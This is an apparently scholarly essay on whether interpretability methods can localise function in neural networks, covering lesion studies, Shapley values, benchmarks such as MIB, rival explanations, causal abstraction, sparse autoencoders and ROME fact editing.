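Two methods gave partly correct results. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly indicated that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. An engineering student would recognize both signals but learn almost nothing from them about how the chip executes an instruction.

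### Was it a fair test?

Drawing the first frame of a game takes a great many operations, and Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. That would help, but lesions still would not isolate the adder. Addition also stops when the clock stops or when the circuit that decodes instructions fails, so the experimenter would get a long list of "addition transistors", many of them outside the adder. To shorten the list, the experimenter would have to compare addition with operations that use the same clock and decoder but not the adder, and choosing those operations would require some idea of how the chip is organized.

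A single transistor may also be too small to have a function worth naming. Engineers explain the chip in terms of adders and registers, which each contain many transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the console's separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But by their measure, losing the graphics chip would look the same as losing the clock, because no frame would appear in either case. A table of single lesions also doesn't show which transistors belong together.

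It is also true that neuroscientists seldom damage every part in turn. They usually start with a hypothesis, whereas Jonas and Kording, who say their target is the "naïve use" of these methods, had none. This objection narrows their conclusion more than the others do. They acknowledge that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one, and that a correct guess about the structure would be reasonably easy to test. Lesions may therefore be a good way to test a hypothesis about a chip, even though lesioning every part is a poor way to arrive at one.

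The last objection is that people designed the chip, whereas brains and neural networks learn. In some ways this should have made the chip easier to analyze, since it is small, behaves the same way every time, and has only one physical type of transistor. But it is also brittle, because 44 percent of its transistors are essential to all three games. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better testing ground. Their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs and transform the total, and some networks predict recordings from the visual cortex. She also cites several studies of such networks in which a unit's selectivity for a stimulus was a poor guide to its importance for the task, so tuning can mislead in trained networks as well as in chips. The obvious way to test the objection is to repeat the lesions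 on a trained network.

### A network of nineteen neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a network that plays Space Invaders. They produced it with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines networks and keeps those that score best. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six represent the possible actions. It averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Its weights stayed fixed throughout the experiment.

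Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed each neuron and each connection, one at a time. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most harm. Yet removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Neuron −4, one of the inputs, excites it, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 dominates the neurons for the other actions, so the player stops moving and gets shot. If the connection from neuron −4 is missing too, nothing drives neuron 0 and the network plays normally again. Neuroscientists call such cases paradoxical lesion effects. In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, a second lesion partly or completely restores a behavior that the first one disrupted.

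Single lesions cannot show this kind of dependence, so Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed many parts at once and calculated Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among the members. Imagine adding the parts to an empty network one at a time:

Shapley value of a part = average, over all possible orders, of (score after adding the part − score before adding it)

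The loop and the excitatory connection make a good example if we simplify the score to 1 when the network plays normally and 0 when it freezes.

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| Loop and excitatory connection | 1 |
| Loop only | 1 |
| Excitatory connection only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Adding the loop before the excitatory connection changes nothing, but adding it afterward raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Adding the excitatory connection first lowers the score by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −0.5. In single lesions, the loop would appear essential and the excitatory connection irrelevant. The Shapley values show that the connection does harm and that the loop is needed to prevent it.

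The real network showed the same pattern. The loop had a high positive value, and the connection from neuron −4 had a large negative value that single lesions had not revealed. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated these values from 1,000 random orders of the connections, because 51 connections form more than two quadrillion sets, too many to test.

They also found that the single lesions that most reduced the score tended to cause the largest changes in how the neurons' activities were correlated, but those changes had no such relationship with the Shapley values. The first two measures agreed because both came from removing one part at a time, so an experimenter could mistake their agreement for independent support for the ranking.

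A Shapley value mostly describes a part's role in badly damaged networks, because on average half of the other parts are missing when the part joins. By this measure neuron 0 is the most important neuron, although the intact network plays about as well without it. Gregory's complaint would be partly fair here too. The value also doesn't show what a part computes, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They learned what the loop does from the neurons' activity during a game. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* adds that a single number can't show when a part contributes. It compares the parts to the players in an orchestra, where losing one violinist matters little because the others cover for them, but losing the whole string section ruins the piece.

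Complete access helps a great deal with this error, because researchers can remove two connections as easily as one. In living brains, they can't test every combination of lesions. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the same method to 150 brain areas in stroke patients, but the strokes determine which areas are damaged together.

### Scoring methods against a known answer

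Watching the activity of 19 neurons is easy, but a language model has far too many components for that, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right ones. One solution is to test the method on a model built to contain a known mechanism. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which component performs which step. These weights are unlike those that training produces, so InterpBench (2024) instead trains small transformers to carry out a specified circuit, which makes the weights more realistic while keeping the circuit known.

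Lindsay is wary of such tests because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them there. Planted mechanisms also favor methods that find the simple explanations people expect, while a trained network may do something nobody has thought of. She would prefer that researchers use a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network, then test it with new experiments. If a method revealed an unexpected mechanism and those experiments supported it, that would be stronger evidence for the method than recovering a familiar program.

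The best-known recent benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), mostly follows this experimental approach. It compares methods on four tasks and five models. In one part, methods must find a circuit, the components and connections that matter most for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark, each method supplies circuits of several sizes and is scored on how faithfully they reproduce the model's behavior. A method that preserves most of the behavior with 5 percent of the connections therefore scores higher than one that needs half of them. This rewards compact circuits that are sufficient for the behavior, but their sufficiency doesn't prove that the full model works the same way.

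The other part of the benchmark tests how well a method locates a particular variable, such as an intermediate result, within a model's activation vectors. The benchmark changes the variable at the location the method found and checks whether the output changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. The researcher names a variable, and DAS searches for directions in activation space that control the output as that variable should. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers don't have to name in advance, did no better than individual neurons.

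This is a bad result for autoencoders, at least on these tasks, but DAS had an advantage. It trains on much the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses for scoring, and the researcher tells it which variable to look for. Its success suggests that current methods are better at locating a variable that someone has already thought of than at discovering a new one. Jonas and Kording concluded the same about adders. A direction can also control the output without being where the network normally stores the variable, as in the three-neuron network with a dormant route.

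Methods are nevertheless improving. In the competition, combining several methods helped researchers find circuits, as did discarding components whose effect on the model's behavior was unstable. Methods that can find curved as well as straight patterns in the activations were substantially better at locating variables. Researchers can use the scores to compare methods, which was impossible when every group chose its own examples.

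### Is a full list of weights an understanding?

Two years after the microprocessor study, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* whether a trained network has the sort of explanation that all these methods look for. They point out that a network's weights and elementary operations describe it completely. Yet nobody can use this description to explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers. The code that trained the network may be less than a hundred lines long, and students understand it.

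Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a system requires a compact description of it, and that some systems don't have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for mastering Go. A network that recognizes objects is also hard to describe compactly, because the world is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. No principle yields these facts, so a network that knows them has to store them. They infer that any description short enough to understand would leave out too much to perform the task. They recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the objective instead, in brains as well as networks.

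A neural network may be harder to summarize than a gas, which can be described by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of everything the animal has learned. Some networks do allow a simple summary. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a linear network with 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. But those connections were chosen to produce that simple structure, so the example is weak evidence that a network shaped by learning can be summarized the same way.

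Lillicrap and Kording allow that a compact account may turn up, and Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect a description shorter than a list of every weight and activation. Training sometimes makes such a description possible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems to memorize its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts handling new ones correctly. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a list of answers with a rule. This shows that a trained network can be simpler than its training examples, but only where the task has a rule to find.

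A better reply distinguishes the information a network stores from how the network uses it. A few pages can explain a library's cataloging system without summarizing the books. Likewise, someone can understand how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin without being able to list every city and capital it has stored. Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives reason to doubt that a short description could replace the whole network, but localization requires only a correct account of what some part contributes.

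Lillicrap and Kording also propose a demanding test of understanding: whether people can write a powerful network directly instead of training it. Researchers have passed a small version of this test, since the hand-built piece of a vision network that Olah mentions worked when they spliced it into the model. That piece handles early vision, where a few regular patterns account for much of what the neurons do. The reply is weaker where the procedure itself, and not just the facts it uses, consists of thousands of special cases. A researcher could then describe each part correctly and still have no explanation of the whole that a person could keep in mind.

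## Can rival explanations fit a network that is completely visible?

Several explanations can fit an investigator's measurements equally well, sometimes because the investigator hasn't measured enough. If a sealed network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and always returns six times the input, the weights could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Anyone who opens the network can read the weights, so an investigator who guessed wrong from outside made an access error.

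Rival explanations can also remain when no evidence is missing. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, under the model's assumptions, determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it alone meets the agreed standards of validity. If several explanations meet those standards, an investigator who has seen everything and calls one of them *the* explanation is making a conceptual error, because further readings would not help.

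A made-up network with two neurons shows how rivals arise. Its inputs, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1, and it computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1:

*u* = 1 + *a* − *b*

*v* = 1 + *b* − *a*

output = max(0, *u* − 1) + max(0, *v* − 1)

| *a* | *b* | *u* | *v* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

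One researcher might count a neuron as "on" only when its value is 2. Then *u* detects "*a* without *b*", *v* detects "*b* without *a*", and the output is 1 when either neuron is on. Another might count a neuron as on at 1 or 2. Then *u* is off only for "*b* without *a*", *v* is off only for "*a* without *b*", and the output is 1 unless both neurons are on. Both accounts correctly describe how to compute XOR and match every number in the table, but "*a* without *b*" is detected by *u* in the first and by *v* in the second.

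We can distinguish the two accounts by running the network on (0, 0) while setting *u* to 0, its value on (0, 1). Under the first account, both neurons are still off, so the output should stay at 0. Under the second, *u* has switched off, so the output should become 1. The formula gives 0, so the second account is wrong. The table records everything that happens in ordinary runs, but complete access also allows experiments like this one.

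### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations would pass the field's tests, so they used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example, a network trained to compute XOR, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

In the first of two searches, they listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They did not count readings that only swapped the names 0 and 1. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid readings, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

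The second search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. A placement of these steps was valid only if every intervention on those neurons changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The search tried only two algorithms and found 159 valid placements, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated both searches on many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose with network size, from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one valid placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The team also trained a larger network to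 tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The circuit counts overstate the problem in one respect. A circuit that computes XOR by itself is sufficient for the behavior, but the intact network may not rely on it alone. If a network contained two copies of the same mechanism and output 1 whenever either copy did, the search would report each copy as a perfect circuit. The two circuits would not be rival explanations, because both copies run every time.

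The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because each passed an intervention test. But that test covers only the neurons that the algorithm involves. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal justification for each component that an explanation leaves out, which would probably rule out some of the rivals.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The algorithm-first search is a simple case of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to values of those variables. To test whether the algorithm matches the network, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations for one variable from the second run into the first. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps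 for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's new output.

The answer depends on what kinds of map the researcher allows. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best at locating variables in the *MIB* benchmark, allows linear maps, in which a variable can occupy a direction that combines many neurons. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

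They proved that the test then rules out almost no algorithm that solves the task. If a network solves a task, an unrestricted map can match it perfectly to any algorithm for that task, given a few further conditions. The most important are that every input produces a distinct pattern of activations in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some pattern that can produce it.

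The map can work roughly like a codebook with an entry for every activation pattern. A researcher looks up a pattern to find which input produced it, then calculates the algorithm's variables for that input. To intervene, the researcher changes a variable and uses the codebook in reverse to find a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The predictions are all correct, but only because whoever wrote the codebook had already run the algorithm.

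Such a map might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and must classify whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables of two plausible algorithms were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, which seemed to show where the network computes them. With flexible nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and this apparent localization disappeared. The most flexible maps even scored above 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights.

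The same result held in language models from the Pythia family, tested on sentences that require the model to name the indirect object. The algorithm's variable was the order in which the two names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of all sizes before training. In the largest model, the match was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map's accuracy, by contrast, rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

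This last result is a reason to restrict researchers to linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues recommend doing so when there is independent reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. They admit they cannot formally justify this preference. The linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so these maps too may partly learn the task instead of finding it in the model.

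Researchers could also report how complex a map must be to reach a given accuracy. Those who use probes have long argued about the trade-off between complexity and accuracy without settling it.

Testing maps on unfamiliar inputs seems more promising, because it requires no assumption about how the network stores information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with different names, as a map that had memorized its training inputs would. But such maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers still have to decide how different the test inputs should be. In the competition based on *MIB*, methods that could find curved patterns were better at locating variables, but some of that improvement might also come from the power of the map.

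### Lists of features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders don't have to name an algorithm first, but they can get several lists of features from the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a privileged list would have to be unique and complete, with atomic features, meaning features that can't be broken down further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 directions, and two trained on a larger model.

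To test completeness, they inserted directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructed the activations more accurately, the new direction carried information it had lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller one already had that information, which was now counted twice. Many directions were new. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768.

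Leask and colleagues tested whether features could be broken into simpler ones. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large autoencoder, to rewrite each direction as a combination of a few simpler directions. The direction for Albert Einstein became a mixture of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of one direction's parts and asked it which of five directions the parts came from. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

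The penalty for using directions favors compound features like this one, just as it favored a single direction for law and music together. Leask and colleagues point out that this happens even when the parts are unrelated, as when one direction for "blue square" replaces separate directions for blue and for square.

The evidence that features are not atomic is incomplete. The simpler directions explained only 55 percent of the variance in the larger list, so the Einstein direction may contain something that none of its parts captures. Small autoencoders miss some features, but that doesn't prove that every list is incomplete. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a privileged list exists. They have shown that enlarging an autoencoder is unlikely to produce one, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

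The subspaces that features occupy may be more stable than the features themselves. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features can change from one autoencoder to the next while their subspaces stay the same. This is possible because many different pairs of vectors can describe the same plane.

### How do networks multiply permutations?

Two teams have disagreed about the algorithm networks use to combine permutations, even though they could read every weight. A permutation is a way of rearranging a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another always has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The network receives two permutations and has to name their product. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains it on 40 percent of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests it on the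 other 8,640. The test uses the same permutations in new pairs, so a network that only memorizes its training examples will fail.

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a number for each possible first permutation and a number for each possible second permutation. It adds the two numbers for the pair it receives, replaces a negative total with zero, and uses the result to raise or lower the scores of the 120 possible answers.

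In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A permutation of five objects corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the product. The network would then test each candidate answer by undoing it. If the candidate is right, all five objects return to where they started, and the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which counts the objects in their original places, is 5. If it is wrong, the sum is at most 3, because nobody can move just one object. The right answer therefore gets the highest score. (The networks use smaller matrices derived from these, but the principle is the same.)

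Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a completely different conclusion. In their account, each neuron checks something much simpler, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. If the first permutation moves object 1 to position *p*, and the second moves whatever is in position *q* to position 5, then object 1 reaches position 5 only if *p* = *q*. The neuron can check this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five values of *p*, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of *q*.

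If *p* and *q* are both 2, the neuron adds 2 and −2 and gets 0. If *p* is 2 and *q* is 4, it adds 2 and 2 and gets 4, so object 1 is not in position 5. If *p* is 4 and *q* is 2, the total is −4, which the neuron replaces with 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers that case. There are 25 such checks, one for each object and position, and together they identify the product. Mathematicians call a set of permutations that all send object 1 to the same position a coset, which gives the account its name.

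In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. In every network they examined, each neuron's numbers were combinations of the entries of one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and also depended on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had noticed. But neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account specified when a neuron's two numbers should cancel, but not what they should add up to otherwise, and many choices would give wrong answers.

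Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves. For permutations of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which each matrix rotates or reflects onto itself. For five objects, the simplest set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, so a full circuit for five objects needs at least 5² = 25 neurons. Both earlier observations follow from their account.

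It also explains why networks in the earlier data learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. The rarer kind needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs is the surest way to establish its accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a shortcut. For each explanation, they built an idealized network that follows it exactly. This network is symmetric, so the right answer leads by the same margin on every pair, and a single run is enough to measure it. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network, and the differences could reduce this lead by at most 7, the real network must also be right.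 The proportion of pairs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

They tried this on 100 trained networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Shuffled points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The middle figure is an average over two groups, because the new explanation guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for roughly half of the networks and guaranteed nothing for the rest. The failed proofs identified networks that Wu and colleagues did not yet understand. When they inspected these networks, they found that many did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points.

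The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to turn Stander and colleagues' informal account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But they also had reason to distrust the evidence for that account. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' supporting interventions on a network that could not work by cosets, the results still favored cosets.

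Biologists can rarely use a test like this, because it requires an exact formula for the system and a definite set of inputs. Explanations score better on it for being both accurate and economical, whereas an intervention can only show whether a prediction comes true. Complete access did not prevent the dispute, which came from inferring an algorithm from the properties of single neurons, but it let the third team measure how much each account explained. Even a good proof doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since another might give an equally good guarantee.

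### When is more than one explanation a mistake?

Williams and colleagues think that researchers worry too much about uniqueness. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one level is real, and a single step at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. If they are right, the fact that autoencoders of different sizes find coarser or finer features is a problem only for someone who assumed there was one correct list of features.

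This is persuasive when the explanations have different purposes. Someone who wants to flag any legal text needs one direction for law, while someone studying how a model handles contracts needs finer ones. The purpose also determines how accurate an explanation has to be. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations even if the model does not store the concept in a perfectly linear way, as long as the approximation is good enough for the effects to be predictable.

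But pluralism does not apply to every set of rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so these cannot all be right in the way that a cell biologist's and a chemist's explanations can. The two readings of the XOR network at the start of this section imply different results when someone changes *u*, and one of them is wrong. The observations behind the matrix and coset accounts were both true, though the accounts looked just as opposed, and the mistake was to treat either one as the whole algorithm.

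A practical way to tell the difference is to look for an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. A researcher with complete access can run any such experiment. If none is possible, the explanations may be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A physicist can correctly use either, but would be wrong to claim that the evidence favors one.

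An engineer who makes this mistake may delete a circuit that is sufficient for an unwanted behavior and find that the behavior continues, because another circuit is also sufficient.

### Can researchers make the explanation unique?

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation could not single one out in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should reject an entirely different account because it needs one more node. In the XOR example, both readings use three logic gates, so simplicity can't decide between them. Which explanation is simplest also depends on the vocabulary, since someone who allowed arithmetic as well as logic could describe the network more briefly as computing the distance between *a* and *b*.

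Constraints on the model itself can do more. Seet and colleagues discuss generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each input:

output = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

If the inputs vary independently, these functions are unique except for constants. For example, adding 5 to *f*₁ and subtracting 5 from *f*₂ doesn't change the output. If every function must average zero, only one set of functions fits. However, such a model can't compute XOR, because the effect of *a* depends on *b*. Adding terms for combinations of inputs removes this limit, but the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

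Seet and colleagues would like designers to build localization into neural networks too, by penalizing networks for connecting many parts. They cite Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a method from Liu and colleagues that gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections. The resulting networks were more modular and performed only slightly worse, though these results were only on small tasks. The positions are also artificial, since the computer running the network needs no more resources for a long connection than for a short one.

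A network with fewer connections has fewer possible circuits, so it should have fewer rival explanations, but it may still have more than one. Méloux and colleagues found a median of 38 circuit interpretations in the smallest networks they searched, which had only two neurons in each hidden layer, although these networks were not trained to be sparse. An explanation of a sparse network also applies only to that network. To apply it to an ordinary network that performs the same task, researchers would have to show that the two work in the same way.

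Hu and colleagues suggest looking instead for whatever stays the same when researchers retrain a network or change its size. They cite two studies from 2024 in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across such changes, while the components that carried it out varied. If this is common, researchers may agree on which algorithm a certain kind of network uses long before they can identify components that carry it out in every such network.

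## Does access help when the function being located is wrongly described?

The teams that disagreed about how networks multiply permutations at least agreed on what the networks were doing. An investigator can also go wrong earlier, by describing the function badly before looking for it. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, such as love of offspring, the urge to acquire property, and poetic talent, and assigned each its own organ in the brain. He judged an organ's size from the shape of the skull above it. Better measurements would have corrected those estimates but not his list of faculties. The urge to acquire property probably draws on several processes that also serve other purposes, so exact recordings from thieves' brains would only have led Gall to assign a precise location to a faculty that doesn't exist as a single unit.

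### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, made a less obvious mistake. For *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he destroyed between a few percent and well over half of each rat's cortex and tested the rats in mazes with different numbers of blind alleys. Some rats learned a maze before the operation and others afterward. He compared each rat's total errors with the size and location of its lesion.

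Rats with larger lesions made more errors, especially in the harder mazes, but the lesion's location seemed to matter little. Lashley concluded that maze learning depends on how much cortex a rat has left, a principle he called mass action, and that one part of the cortex can largely stand in for another. He didn't claim this for every ability, and accepted that rats need their visual cortex to recognize patterns.

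Critics, including the psychologist Walter Hunter, replied that a rat uses several senses at once to find its way through a maze. Suppose a rat uses sight, touch and hearing, each sense depends on a different third of the cortex, and losing any one sense adds 20 errors. Removing any one of these thirds then adds 20 errors, and removing any two adds 40. The number of errors depends only on how much cortex is removed, even though each third does a job the others can't.

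Lashley had a good answer to the simplest version of this criticism. He trained blind rats on a maze and then removed their visual cortex, and they lost much of what they had learned. The rats could not have been relying on sight, so the visual cortex must contribute something else to maze running, unless the lesions also damaged tissue beneath it.

Complete access would have shown Lashley exactly which tissue each lesion destroyed and which signals each rat was using at each turn, and he might then have given up the idea that a lesion's location hardly matters. But he also scored "maze learning" as one quantity. If he had kept doing so, perfect recordings would not have changed his totals, which would still have risen with lesion size.

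### Where does a model store a fact?

Language models can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so something in their weights must supply the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, then restored one activation at a time from a normal run and measured how much that helped:

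effect = (probability of "Seattle" with noise and the restored activation) − (probability with noise alone)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the outputs of attention layers recovered at most 1.6. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recognize the subject and add memorized information about it, and that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

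To test the idea, they tried to rewrite single facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP layer as a memory. The neurons' activity for "Space Needle" is a key, *k*, and the layer's output, *Wk*, contains what the model recalls. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first search for an output *v*\* that makes the model say "Paris". They then change the matrix so that for any neuron activity *x*,

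new output = *Wx* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)(*q* · *x*)

They scale the vector *q* so that *q* · *k* = 1. For the Space Needle, the output is therefore *Wk* + *v*\* − *Wk* = *v*\*, as intended. They choose the direction of *q* to keep *q* · *x* close to zero for other subjects, so that the output hardly changes.

On a test of 10,000 statements, models edited this way gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, but training one layer further on the new answer worked 99.6 percent of the time. Changing an answer by editing one location is therefore weak evidence that the old answer came from there. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder test, and reported that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects.

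### Does tracing show where to edit?

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, causal tracing should predict which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

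The team then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn, and scored each edit by the probability that the model gave to the false answer:

rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability of the target answer from 0.01 to 0.90 has a rewrite score of 0.89 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.90. The correlation between a fact's rewrite score and its tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

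These percentages make tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model has to give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

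Edits made with ROME succeed at nearly every layer, which undermines the use of a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored. If edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, success in a given layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there.

The likely explanation is that "Where is the fact stored?" combines three questions: which weights supply "Seattle" when the model recalls it, which activations carry the answer afterward, and which weights someone could change to get a different answer. Suppose layer 5 adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle", and layer 20 normally adds nothing for any city. An editor who makes layer 20 add 8 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer, although layer 5 still supplies "Seattle". Tracing would point to layer 5 and the edit would show that changing layer 20 is enough, and both results would be correct. The editor could even appear to erase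 the fact by making layer 20 subtract 8 from the logit for "Seattle".

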